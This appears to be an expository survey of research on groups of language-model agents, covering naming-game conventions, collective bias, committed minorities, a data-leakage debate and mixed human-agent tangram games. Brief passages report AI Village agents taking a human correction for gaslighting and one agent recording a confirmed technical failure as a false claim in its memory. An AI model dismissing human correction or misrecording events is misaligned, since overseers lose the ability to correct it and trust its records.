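# Groups of language models, with and without people, as a way to study cooperation and culture

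## What is studied when language models are put in a group

A large language model is a program that, after training on a large amount of text, continues whatever text it receives. Most research studies one model answering one person. In newer research, most of it from 2023 onward, several models interact with each other, often with people in the same group. Researchers study whether the members coordinate their choices, whether they settle into shared habits, whether content changes as they pass it around, and whether any of them will give something up for the others. Social scientists have long asked such questions about groups of people. With language models, researchers can also read, copy or delete nearly everything the models carry over from one moment to the next.

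### How an agent takes part

A language model on its own only turns one text into another, so it needs ordinary code around it before it can join a group. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the harness, which builds the model's prompts, processes its answers, calls tools and keeps track of the current state. The model and harness together make an agent, which is a language model run in a loop with a prompt, some record of past events and a set of permitted actions.

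*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) uses one of the simplest loops. Its agents play a naming game, in which two randomly paired agents each pick a letter from a list and score points if the letters match. Before each pick, the harness assembles a prompt. The system prompt gives the rules, the payoffs and the answer format. The rest lists the agent's last five rounds (its own choice, the partner's choice, whether they matched, and the points) and asks the model to think step by step and predict the player's next choice. The harness extracts a letter from the model's reply, compares it with the partner's, and updates both records. The prompt never mentions a population. It describes the agent as an outside observer predicting a player's move, and the researchers count the prediction as the move. An agent can therefore take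 part in a group by completing a text about a game between two players.

Nothing is learned in the weights during such a run. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training sets, and *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes that most agents run on models whose weights stay fixed after training, so that any adaptation has to come from the input. *Scaling Self-Evolving Agents via Parametric Memory* (2026) has a notation that makes this exact. Slightly simplified, an agent's action at step $t$ is a random draw:

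$$a_t \sim \pi_{\theta_0+\Delta_t}(\,\cdot \mid q, h_t, m_t)$$

The text consists of the task prompt $q$, the working context $h_t$ and a written memory $m_t$. The weights consist of a fixed part $\theta_0$ and an added part $\Delta_t$ that changes during the run. The paper proposes the added part, which is zero throughout the run for an ordinary agent. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, explains that most deployed agents keep their memory outside the weights because a fact inside the weights is hard to find, hard to delete and takes a lot of compute to update.

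An ordinary group's memory is stored entirely in text. If a researcher deletes an agent's record, the agent returns to its starting state. Two agents with the same model, settings and text have the same probabilities for their next reply, so when agents share a model and settings, any difference between them comes from their texts or from chance in sampling the reply. Agents that run on the same or similarly trained models also share a prior, a common set of starting tendencies, and its effects can look like something the group produced. In the simulated town of *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), an agent described her neighbour Adam Smith as an economist who had written *Wealth of Nations*. Nobody in the town had told her that. The description came from what the model had learned in training about the eighteenth-century author of the same name.

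Five rounds of a letter game fit easily into a prompt. Two days in a simulated town do not, and the harness then has to choose what the model will see. Park and colleagues stored every event as a sentence and gave each sentence a score, the sum of three numbers scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \text{recency} + \text{importance} + \text{relevance}$$

Recency decays by a factor of 0.995 for each game hour since the last retrieval. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the event occurs, and relevance measures how close the sentence is in meaning to the current situation. The harness puts the top-scoring sentences that fit into the prompt. From time to time, it also prompts the model for general conclusions about recent events and stores them as further memories.

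The AI Village, a long-running project in which agents with their own computers pursue shared goals, relies on summaries instead. According to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an agent takes one action per turn and after 40 actions must decide what to add to its memory file. When the file grows too long, the agent condenses it, which preserves conclusions better than doubts. In one game, the other agents voted out an agent that had suffered a technical failure. Although an administrator confirmed that the failure was real, one agent still recorded the episode in its memory as a false claim of platform issues, and its later turns start from that entry.

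### Coordination, convention, norm, cooperation, culture

When two drivers meet on a narrow lane, they can pass each other if both pull over to their left or both to their right. This is an example of coordination, which means fitting one's choice to others' choices when everyone gains from doing so. When a whole country drives on the right, that choice has become a convention, one of several equally good ways of acting that members of a group follow because they expect the others to follow it. Ashery and colleagues similarly define conventions as unwritten, arbitrary patterns of behaviour that a group shares.

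A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group expect each other to follow, and they object to or punish breaches of it. For example, someone who pushes into a queue gains a place, and the people behind object. A convention can last without anyone objecting, because a person who breaks it, such as a driver on the wrong side of the road, is the first to suffer. The literature uses these terms loosely. Ashery and colleagues write of "norm change" when a population switches from one letter to another, though their agents can only name letters and so cannot reproach a partner.

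Cooperation means accepting a loss, or forgoing a gain, to benefit others in the group. Households cooperate, for example, when they pay into a common fund to repair a shared road, even though each would be better off if the others paid and it did not. In everyday usage, "cooperative" can simply mean agreeable, which is misleading here. Park and colleagues found their townspeople "overly cooperative", meaning that an agent planning a party rarely said no to suggestions, even those that didn't suit her character. They suspected that the cause was instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. But no payoff was at stake when she agreed, so her agreeableness is not evidence of what such an agent would do if agreeing would leave it worse off.

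A greeting is a small piece of culture if newcomers pick it up and still use it after the people who taught it have left. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) use a definition from the study of cultural evolution, in which culture is information that can affect individuals' behaviour and that they acquire from other individuals through social transmission. For agents, it makes sense to add that the behaviour or idea must persist as members or conversations change. A population of agents can agree on a letter within one run and lose the agreement when the program ends and the records vanish. To test whether the population has a culture, one would add agents with empty records and see whether they adopt the letter and pass it on.

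### Two starting points from 2023

*Generative Agents* and *Machine culture* both appeared in 2023, and both are history by now. They came at the subject from opposite ends.

To create believable characters, Park and colleagues gave each of 25 agents a one-paragraph biography and placed them in Smallville, a small town in the style of a video game. The agents ran on gpt-3.5-turbo. One agent, Isabella, started out intending to hold a Valentine's Day party, and another, Sam, intending to run for mayor. After two days of game time, the researchers interviewed all 25 agents. The number who knew about the party had risen from one to thirteen, and the number who knew about Sam's candidacy from one to eight. To rule out invention, the researchers found the conversation in which each agent had heard the news. The number of pairs of agents who knew of each other rose from about 50 to about 222, out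 of 300 possible pairs. Five of the twelve agents who had heard about the party from someone else attended. Of the other seven, three said they had other commitments, and four expressed interest when asked but had never planned to go.

These numbers come from a single session, meaning one run of one group from start to finish. The session is the independent unit in any group experiment because members of a group influence each other. The thirteen agents who heard about the party got the news through connected conversations, and in a second run it might have stopped spreading early. In the better-controlled part of the study, a hundred people ranked agents' interview answers by believability. The full system ranked above versions without some or all of the memory, and above answers that paid workers had written in character. These rankings measure how believable the answers seemed to readers.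 The study could not determine whether news travels through a real town as fast as it did in Smallville.

Brinkmann and colleagues asked how machines are changing human culture. They define "machine culture" as culture that machines mediate or generate, and they sort its effects by the three properties that make culture an evolving system: variation, transmission and selection. Image generators add variation, chatbots change transmission when students learn from them, and recommender systems change selection by determining what people see. Their most persuasive example is the board game Go. The quality of professional players' decisions, as rated by a strong Go program, barely changed between 1950 and 2016, then rose abruptly after the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Besides copying AlphaGo, players began to find moves unlike both its own and those of earlier human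 players.

Go has unusually clean records, with decades of games from before the machine arrived. Most of culture has no such baseline, and Brinkmann and colleagues list separating machine influence from other influences as an open problem. *Machine culture* presents a framework and a research agenda but no group experiment of its own. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) returns to the framework and puts more weight on the loop in which people shape models by choosing among them and the models in turn shape people.

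### Stand-ins and participants

The two works also use language models for different purposes. In Smallville the agents stand in for people. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) explains the appeal of this: agents could be cheap and flexible proxies where experiments with people would be costly, slow or ethically doubtful. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) calls the idea that agents can replace people the substitution thesis, and describes a way it can fail unnoticed. An agent's answers to a short survey might show that it opposes some view and is closed to persuasion, yet the agent might then agree with that view in conversation. The survey answers and the conversation each look human on their own, but not when compared.

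Other critics doubt that better models would solve the problem. *Too Human to Model* (2025) argues that talking agents are too detailed to be an abstract model of a social process and too artificial to explain one. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) objects that agents vary too little, with their answers converging on the most probable response. Park and colleagues themselves wrote that their agents "should never be a substitute for real human input" in studies and design.

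The alternative is to study agents as participants in their own right. Ashery and colleagues state that they do not treat models as proxies for people. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) base a research programme on this approach, arguing that agents now interact in shared networks and that the results deserve study whether or not they resemble anything human.

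The same observation can mean different things depending on whether the agents stand in for people or are themselves the subject of study. Isabella's inability to refuse a suggestion is an error if she represents a café owner, but a finding if the question is how agents with this training behave together. Uniform answers are a defect in a simulated electorate, but may be the most important fact about a group of agents when companies run thousands of copies of one model. Researchers do mix up the two purposes. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* cites Ashery and colleagues as evidence that agents may inherit and amplify social biases from their training data, but that study's main experiments concern preferences among letters of the alphabet, and its agents were never meant to represent people.

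A claim about the agents themselves, rather than about people, still has to hold for agents other than the ones in the experiment, with other models and differently worded prompts. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) demands such checks only for simulations of human collective behaviour, but a pattern that disappears when someone rewords the instructions is poor evidence about agents too.

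### Open spaces, mixed groups, closed populations

The groups themselves come in three designs, which differ in how much the researcher decides in advance.

In an open space, people and agents come and go, and the researcher mostly watches. Examples include the AI Village and Act I, a chat community in which people and models take part as peers. The Village began with four agents running two hours a day and, by Kozobarich's account, now has 27 running eight hours a day, with a new goal every one to three weeks. She calls it "closer to a field site" than a controlled experiment. It has models from several companies, real tools and months of history, which make it richer, and perhaps more realistic, than a controlled experiment. It also produces events nobody would have thought to script. For example, the agents once spent a day looking for a document that did not exist, and when humans told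 them so, they took the correction for gaslighting. But such an episode happens only once, in a group whose membership, goals and software keep changing, and there is no second Village to compare it with. Researchers can have even less control on Moltbook, a social network for agents, where Lee and colleagues point out that public posts do not reveal how far an agent's owner was steering it.

In a controlled experiment with mixed groups, people and agents interact under rules set by the researcher, ideally with human-only groups for comparison. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) illustrates the advantages of this design, which don't depend on the kind of machine used. The researchers randomly assigned people to 30 populations, each with five successive generations of eight players. In 15 populations, three of the eight first-generation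 players were machines; the other 15 populations were entirely human. Since the machines appeared only in the first generation, any trace of their strategies in the last must have passed through people. Participants knew that some players might be machines but not which ones, so this knowledge could not influence whom they copied. Random assignment allows causal conclusions, and the human participants add realism that prompts cannot provide. The weakness of the design is that it is hard to repeat many times. The sample size for the comparison is 30 populations, not the 1,200 player slots in them, and each additional population needs new recruits because people who have already played cannot start again without that experience.

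In a closed population, every member is an agent and the researcher writes everything they see. Ashery and colleagues could shuffle the order of the letters for every agent at every turn to rule out list position as the reason for a preference. They could also swap in a different model or raise the population from 24 to 200. They could even fill every agent's record with the same five rounds, which is impossible with people. Runs are also cheap to repeat when each turn is short, though this depends more on the set-up than on the absence of people. Two days of Smallville took several days to compute and cost thousands of dollars, which helps explain why the findings about the town's social life come from a single run.

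A closed population gives no assurance that the world outside resembles the prompt. Lee and colleagues say a true society of agents needs objectives that members can pursue against each other, common rules, autonomy, and a large population in sustained contact. They find no existing system that meets all four conditions. They criticize the naming game for having interchangeable agents and only two competing conventions. The second criticism applies to only some of its experiments, since the main runs offered ten letters. The first is fair, but the interchangeable agents also make the design useful. When agents begin with the same model, the same rules and empty records, and still agree on one letter out of ten, the researcher has very few possible causes to consider.

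## How a population of language models settles on a convention

Luc Steels introduced the naming game in 1995, and the standard version needs only artificial agents that follow a few fixed rules. Ashery and colleagues use this version as their theoretical benchmark. Each agent keeps a list of words for an object, and every list starts empty. At each step, two randomly chosen agents meet, one as speaker and one as hearer. The speaker says a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has the word, both agents delete every other word from their lists. If not, the hearer adds it.

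A word that many agents know is more likely to produce a match, and each match removes the other words from both agents' lists, so the word becomes even more common. Eventually every agent has the same single word. No word starts with an advantage, so which one remains is a matter of chance.

In 2015, Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli ran the game with people, who tried in pairs to settle on the same name. Nobody directed the participants centrally, and none of them could see the whole population (Bin Tareaf, 2026, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*). They still reached a shared convention when anyone could meet anyone. No global convention emerged when participants could only meet their neighbours along a line, or had four partners each in a random network (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026, *Network topology shapes consensus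 and vulnerability in LLM populations*).

### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Ashery and colleagues kept the game but had 24 language model agents play it, with ten letters as the words to choose from. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Nothing rewarded agreement across the population. The prompt describes a game of 100 rounds between Player 1 and a single Player 2, not a population. It also has the model give its letter before its reason, so that its written reasoning cannot influence its choice.

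Populations of all four models reached consensus. At first, several letters were about equally popular and most pairs failed to match. Then one letter became more popular than the rest and quickly took over. Populations of three of the models agreed on a letter by population round 15, while those of Llama-2-70b-Chat, the oldest model, took longer. If a population round contains as many interactions as there are agents, which is how Passaro and colleagues count, 15 rounds are 360 interactions, or 30 turns per agent. Populations of 200 agents converged in about the same number of population rounds, and populations also reached consensus when there were 26 letters to choose from. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact speeds may not hold for newer models.

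The success rate rose much as it does in the classic game, which suggests that agreement arises in a similar way, with each match making the next one more likely. But the result depends on the model and the prompt. Bin Tareaf used the same population size, number of names and memory with twelve open-weight models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Ten formed conventions. Llama-3.1-8B never did under the standard prompt, but always did when the prompt gave its agents a self-interested character. Phi-3 formed a convention in 90% of sessions when the prompt described the agent's character in a sentence, and in none when the same description appeared as a table.

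### Collective bias

In the classic game, each of the ten letters would win equally often. In the language-model populations, some letters won far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, meaning that a group settles on one option more often than on equally good alternatives.

Populations sometimes favour a letter because individual agents prefer it from the start. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, populations converged on A because agents overwhelmingly picked it before they had any record of earlier interactions. With the ten-letter pool, which left out A, the first picks of Llama-2-70b-Chat and Claude-3.5-Sonnet showed no detectable preference. Their populations still converged on some letters more often than others, though 20 sessions for Llama and 27 for Claude are too few to rank the ten letters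 precisely.

To trace where the favourites come from, the researchers cut the pool to two letters, Q and M, and measured how a Llama-3.1-70B agent responds to each likely history. With an empty record, it picks M with probability 0.508, which 10,000 samples could not distinguish from an even split. After one round, it follows a simple rule almost without exception. If the letters matched, it repeats its letter (99.4% of the time), and if they did not, it switches to the partner's letter (97.3%). Averaged over the four possible records, the probability of M is

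$$\frac{0.951+0.005+0.003+0.990}{4}=0.487,$$

which is again too close to even for the test to detect a preference.

Two rounds allow 16 records, but an agent that follows the rule can produce only eight of them. The table below pairs each of these with its mirror image, in which Q and M trade places. "Q/M" means that the agent picked Q and its partner picked M. An agent that treated the letters alike would pick M after one record as often as it picks Q after the mirror image, so the two probabilities of M would add to 1.

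| What happened | Record | Probability of M next | Mirror image | Probability of M next | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed twice | Q/M, M/Q | 0.549 | M/Q, Q/M | 0.848 | 1.397 |
| Missed, then matched | Q/M, M/M | 1.000 | M/Q, Q/Q | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| Matched, then missed | Q/Q, Q/M | 0.936 | M/M, M/Q | 0.159 | 1.095 |
| Matched twice | M/M, M/M | 0.999 | Q/Q, Q/Q | 0.011 | 1.010 |

All four sums exceed 1. The average over the eight records is

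$$\frac{0.549+1.000+0.848+0.004+0.936+0.011+0.159+0.999}{8}=0.563.$$

Almost four fifths of the tilt towards M comes from agents that have missed twice. Under the rule, such an agent should switch again. It does so 84.8% of the time when that means switching to M, but only 45.1% of the time when it means switching to Q.

The game amplifies even a mild preference of 56 to 44 for M. If both agents in a pair pick M with probability 0.563, they match on M with probability $0.563^2\approx 0.32$ and on Q with probability $0.437^2\approx 0.19$. Matches on M are then about 1.7 times as common as matches on Q, and agents nearly always repeat a letter that has just produced a match. More agents therefore choose M in the next round, their partners see it more often, and the gap widens until Q disappears. Ashery and colleagues think the table understates the effect, because in a real session some partners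 have played more rounds and prefer M more strongly.

A single agent is unbiased when its record is empty, but the table shows that it treats Q and M differently once it has a history. The researchers' description of the bias as emerging from individually unbiased agents is therefore true only of agents with empty records. The group supplies the histories and amplifies the difference. One could detect a bias of this kind without running a population, by testing a single agent on many records instead of only an empty one.

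Instruction tuning doesn't seem to cause the bias. Ashery and colleagues repeated the measurement on the version of Llama-3.1-70B without instruction tuning, using two random character strings. The model had almost no initial preference between the strings but showed a strong bias by the second interaction.

Later work suggests that the outcome is less a matter of luck. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction can amplify a model's individual preference, create a new one or override an existing one, and that the effect of group size is non-linear and depends on the model. Above a critical population size, simulations match deterministic predictions, so the model and the starting conditions determine which option wins. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) studies naming games in populations that contain several models, across seven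 model families, and finds that the stronger model's convention takes over. Its explanation is that models tend to name whatever fills most of their memory, and that larger models do this more strongly.

### Committed minorities and critical mass

To test how firmly a population holds a convention, researchers add a committed minority, agents that use the alternative whatever their partners do. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention. In theoretical models, it ranges from 10% to 40% of the population, depending on their assumptions. In 2018, Centola and colleagues found a threshold of about 25% in groups of people. Estimates from outside the laboratory vary far more. Ashery and colleagues cite figures from 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes to 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership.

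In the experiment, every agent began with a record of unbroken success on one letter, and the committed agents promoted the other. When the committed agents reached a critical mass, the whole population switched. Below that threshold, the population stayed mixed because the committed agents never switched. The letter that tended to win when agents started with no history was also harder to overturn. The critical mass ranged from 2% for Llama-3-70B to 67% for Llama-2-70b-Chat.

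This range is less informative than it looks because it mixes differences between models with differences between set-ups. The 2% is one agent in a population of 48 that remembered three rounds. The 67% is 16 agents in a population of 24 that remembered five rounds, and 16 of 24 is no longer a minority. The criteria for success also differed. For most models, the population had to switch within 30 population rounds. For Llama-3-70B, the researchers first looked for the smallest group that could overturn the weaker letter, then allowed the same amount of time for the stronger one. Any such deadline makes the threshold partly a measure of speed, because a minority that would have won in round 40 counts as having failed.

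Populations of Llama-3.1-70B abandoned the weaker letter even without committed agents. The weaker letter is better described as an unstable convention for this model than as a very fragile one with a critical mass of zero, because agents that had only succeeded with it still strayed from it often enough for the other letter to take hold.

Passaro and colleagues, whose group includes all three researchers from the 2025 experiment, defined critical mass the same way for every model, as the smallest committed share that overturned the convention in at least half of the sessions. Instead of letters, they used eleven pairs of words such as "she" and "he" or "tall" and "short". Their agents picked words using probabilities that the *Group size effects* study had already extracted from each model, so no language model was queried during the game. That study had extracted probabilities for every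 record an agent can have, at most 1,365 for two words and five remembered rounds, and had checked that agents drawing from them behave much like live models. Simulating a population of 10,000 agents this way takes little compute.

The table gives the median across the word pairs for populations of 10,000 agents, with the committed agents placed at random. In the fully connected populations, any two agents can meet, while in the sparse networks each agent has four fixed partners.

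| Model | Overturning the favoured word, fully connected | Same, four partners | Overturning the other word, fully connected | Same, four partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |

Uneven criteria therefore do not explain the large differences between models. Bin Tareaf, who tested committed shares between 10% and 40%, also found a spread. Of the nine models tested that had formed conventions, seven switched at 20%, 30% or 40%, and two never switched. The human figure of 25% falls inside these ranges, but almost any figure between 10% and 40% would too, so this is little evidence that the models resemble people.

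### The data-leakage dispute

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the conventions of the 2025 experiment emerged spontaneously. They first object that the simulation code contains the classic rule that agents keep only the last matched word, which would make it trivial that they repeat it. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, the three original researchers (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) defend the rule as a standard part of the game and say the interesting problem is instead how pairs that have agreed on different words come to agree with each other.

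The published method offers each agent the full list of letters at every turn, and the Llama-3.1-70B agent described above still picked the other letter in a small fraction of cases after a match. So the model repeats a successful letter because of its record of earlier rounds, not because the code forces it to. The agents in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) also get the full list each time, and the algorithm has no deletion rule, but the populations still narrowed ten letters down to a few.

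The charge of leakage is more serious. Research on coordination games is probably in the models' training data, so they may recognise the game and reproduce the known result. To test this, Barrie and Törnberg showed the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move is after a success, and how the game would converge globally. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Many, though fewer, predicted convergence on one choice. An agent that works out a convention would behave the same as one that reproduces a remembered convention, which is what "observationally equivalent" means in the title. The critics argue that new symbols would not help because the structure of the game would stay recognisable. They would be more convinced by a game that no model can have seen, or by strict control over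 the training data.

Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked the models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every tested model answered "one player" all five times, whereas several people in the 2015 experiment guessed at some point that their partner had changed. The models' advice is to lock in the first letter that brings a match. If all agents followed this advice, different pairs would lock in different letters and the population would never agree. The populations did agree, so the agents cannot have been following it. The reply also cites committed minorities, which could not succeed if agents were acting out a script, and the Llama-3.1-70B populations that dropped a letter on which everyone had been succeeding.

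Barrie and Törnberg establish that most of these models can identify the kind of game and a sensible strategy for it. Convergence alone is therefore poor evidence that the models would have invented coordination without training on text about it. But they do not show that this knowledge produces the consensus. An agent cannot work out which letter 24 agents will end up sharing just from the fact that matching a partner is rewarded.

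Some of the reply's arguments are stronger than others. The success of committed minorities only rules out a crude kind of leakage, in which agents follow a script regardless of what their partners do. An agent that had learned from textbooks to copy its recent partners would also give way to a persistent minority. Published material about coordination games is a less plausible explanation for the preference for M over Q, or for a population abandoning a letter that was working. Those results could still come from training more broadly, if it gave the agents a shared prior about letters and patterns of letters. The reply also cites as evidence of emergence that sessions of the same population don't always end on the same letter, but the later finding that large populations become predictable weakens that argument.

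Bin Tareaf tested how much agents rely on such common starting points. In the basic version of that experiment, every agent saw the ten names in the same order, so agents could agree by favouring the same position in the list. When each agent had its own order, seven of the eight models tested converged every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long, and the eighth converged in two of three sessions. Bin Tareaf concludes that conventions form through a shared prior over the names, and that agents adjust to each other once the experiment disrupts that prior. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the letters from the start, so a common list position cannot explain their result. A shared bias toward certain letters may explain part of it for the two Llama 3 models, whose first picks were uneven.

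Leakage is easier to demonstrate in a game with a well-known human result. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, which normally leaves both with nothing. People tend to reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that rejecting an offer earned 40 points, which made it best to reject anything lower. Only one of the twelve models did so consistently. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if applying the human threshold. The original researchers chose the naming game partly to avoid this problem, because there was no earlier result indicating which letter should win.

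The dispute matters most when agents stand in for people, because a simulation that matches laboratory results may only reflect recall of the training data, which gives no new evidence about people. If the agents are the subject, what they settle on still counts as a convention even if they reach it because they were all trained on texts about game theory. Barrie and Törnberg point out that prior knowledge affects people too, since economics students are more likely than others to reach the predicted outcomes in coordination games.

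### Fixed neighbours and memory

In the 2025 experiment, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instead gave each of 16 agents three fixed partners and let them remember two, five or ten interactions. The agents, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, again chose from ten letters, and with no past interactions to go on, they picked each letter nearly equally often. The researchers tested eight networks and ran 18 sessions for each combination of network and memory, 432 in all. Within about 200 interactions, the median session had narrowed to three letters or fewer, but fewer than half of the sessions had settled on one.

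With 16 agents, 200 interactions give each agent 25 turns on average, close to the 30 turns that correspond to population round 15 in the 2025 experiment, so the number of turns alone does not explain the difference. Part of it comes from how the studies measured agreement. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted every letter that appeared in a window of 20 interactions, so a letter picked once counted as a surviving convention, whereas Ashery and colleagues tracked how often pairs matched. Another part comes from how long agents take to settle. In networks where information travels quickly between any two agents, sessions in which agents remembered two interactions settled after 419 interactions on average, and by the end pairs matched 99.6% of the time.

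The remaining difference probably comes from the fixed partners. Four of the networks, which the researchers call centralized, contain clusters of agents that mostly meet each other or are otherwise far from the rest. One cluster soon agrees on a letter and keeps reinforcing it, while another does the same with a different letter. Several conventions therefore survived to the end of these sessions, even though pairs matched 89% to 94% of the time. Agents that connect different parts of a network matched less often than others in the same network.

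Longer memory left more conventions alive in both kinds of network. Its effect on speed, however, ran in opposite directions:

| Network type | Interactions until settled, memory of 2 | Interactions until settled, memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralized | 419 | 615 |
| Centralized | 926 | 190 |

"Settled" here means that the number of letters in use had stopped changing much, and in the centralized networks it usually stopped above one. The agents' decision rule helps to explain the pattern. Their choices fit a rule called fictitious play, in which a player assumes that partners will go on choosing as often as before what they have chosen so far. If $b(i)$ is the share of remembered interactions in which the partner picked letter $i$, the expected payoff from picking it is

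$$U(i)=100\,b(i)-50\,[1-b(i)],$$

so the best choice is the letter that partners have used most. An agent that remembers ten interactions needs more contrary evidence to change its letter than one that remembers two. This slows agreement where an agent hears many different letters, and speeds up local agreement where it keeps hearing the same one.

Other models may follow the same rule as Gemini. When the researchers gave them 240 of the recorded histories, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%. This comparison covers only single decisions, and small differences in these can add up over a session, as the Q and M example shows.

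The form of memory also matters, at least between two agents. In *From Signals to Structure* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), a sender and a receiver had to invent a code for eight objects. Each saw its last 20 interactions, and in some sessions each could also rewrite a private notebook after every round. With 25 possible messages, pairs with notebooks reached 87% accuracy (guessing would give 25%), the most reliable result in the study. But with 27 messages, the notebook made no difference by the end, and a list of separately stored entries made things worse because outdated entries piled up. Three sessions per condition are too few to explain these reversals.

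Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not include a population in which everyone could meet everyone, so their study alone can't separate the effect of the network from that of the model or the prompt. Passaro and colleagues could isolate the network's effect because they placed identical agents in different networks. Three of their four models consistently took longer to reach consensus in sparser networks. QwQ-32B took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long with four partners per agent as in a fully connected population, depending on the word pair, but never more than 1.8 times as long with 16 partners. The fourth model, Llama-3.1-70B, showed no consistent pattern. Sparse connections mostly delayed consensus rather than preventing it. In 42 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every session reached consensus on every network. These networks were random, so they contained few tight clusters,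 and the agents chose between two words instead of ten, which probably explains why lasting splits like those in the 16-agent study were so rare.

In a few cases, the network changed which word the agents settled on, or whether they agreed at all. When 100,000 GPT-4o agents chose between "she" and "he", they settled on "she" in every session when fully connected, and on "he" in every session when each agent had four partners. Llama-3.1-70B agents never agreed on "young" or "old" in a fully connected population of 1,000 or more, but always did when each had four fixed partners. They failed to agree again when the researchers reshuffled all the connections before each interaction, so the agents needed to meet the same partners repeatedly, not just have few of them.

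The position of committed agents mattered more consistently. Some networks have hubs, agents with far more connections than the rest. In the most uneven network, the median critical mass was 35% when the committed agents sat at the least connected positions, 16% at random positions and 3% at the hubs. This order was the same for all four models. Hubs take part in more interactions, so a committed agent there reaches more partners in the same time. The 2025 design used a fully connected population, where all positions are equivalent, so it could not have revealed this weakness.

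## Conventions in groups of people and language models

Agents that run on the same model start with similar habits, which makes it easier for them to agree, while people bring different habits. To see what happens when people and agents have to agree with each other, Chen, Liu and colleagues ran a convention game in mixed groups and varied the number of agents (*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, 2026).

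Each group had 24 members, who all saw the same tangram, an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the platform paired the members at random. Each partner wrote one English sentence describing the figure, and only then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. There was no correct description, so members did best by writing whatever their partners would write. People earned up to 2 yuan per round, or lost up to 1, depending on the score. They knew that a partner could be an AI, but not whether their group included any AI agents, or how many.

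Because sentences can be more or less alike, whereas letters either match or don't, the platform scored how similar two sentences were. It used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two sentences' lists, and it is close to 1 when the sentences have nearly the same meaning. The researchers measured consensus as the average similarity across all 276 pairs of members in the last round.

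The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that accepts images as well as text. As in Ashery and colleagues' naming game, the prompt described a game with one other player, called Player 2, and never mentioned a group.

### Three regimes of agent share

| Share of agents | Agents | People | Final similarity | Pairs of one person and one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 24 | 0.695 | 0 |
| 12.5% | 3 | 21 | 0.751 | 63 |
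| 33.3% | 8 | 16 | 0.534 | 128 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 | 144 |
| 75% | 18 | 6 | 0.725 | 108 |

Compared with the all-human group, similarity was 8.0% higher with three agents, 23.1% and 14.5% lower at the two middle shares of agents, and slightly higher when agents made up 75% of the group. Chen and colleagues interpret these results as three regimes, in which a few agents help people agree, a middle share disrupts agreement, and a large share restores it around the agents' conventions.

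To find out who had adapted to whom, the researchers averaged the first-round sentences of the people and the agents separately, then measured how much closer each member had moved to the other side's average by round 40. In the group with three agents, the agents moved further than the people (0.822 on average, against 0.575), but with so few agents the difference was not statistically significant. In groups where agents made up 33.3% or more of the members, the people moved further.

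The dip in the middle needs less explanation than it might seem to. Suppose people and agents each settle on a wording of their own, with a similarity of 0.8 between members of the same camp and 0.4 between members of different camps. If $m$ is the share of pairs that mix the camps, the group's average is

$$0.8-0.4\,m,$$

which gives 0.71, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.64 for the four mixed groups. The average falls and rises again even though each camp agrees as well as it would have done alone. The measured values differ from this pattern in two ways. The lowest is at 33.3% rather than 50%, and 0.725 is well above what these two separate camps would produce at 75%. Together with the movement data, the high value at 75% suggests that the six people really did come over to the agents' wording.

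### From a rabbit to triangles

The groups with 12.5% and 75% agents agreed about equally well, but on very different descriptions. The lasting vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" in the groups with 12.5% agents, and "triangle" and "square" in those with 75%. A larger Qwen model rated the sentences from the last five rounds on scales from 0 to 1. Sentences from the groups with 12.5% agents scored higher than those from the groups with 75% for comparing the figure to something real (0.802 against 0.050), treating it as a whole rather than as a list of parts (0.685 against 0.353), and describing an action (0.385 against zero). Ratings by two models from other companies, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, differed in the same direction.

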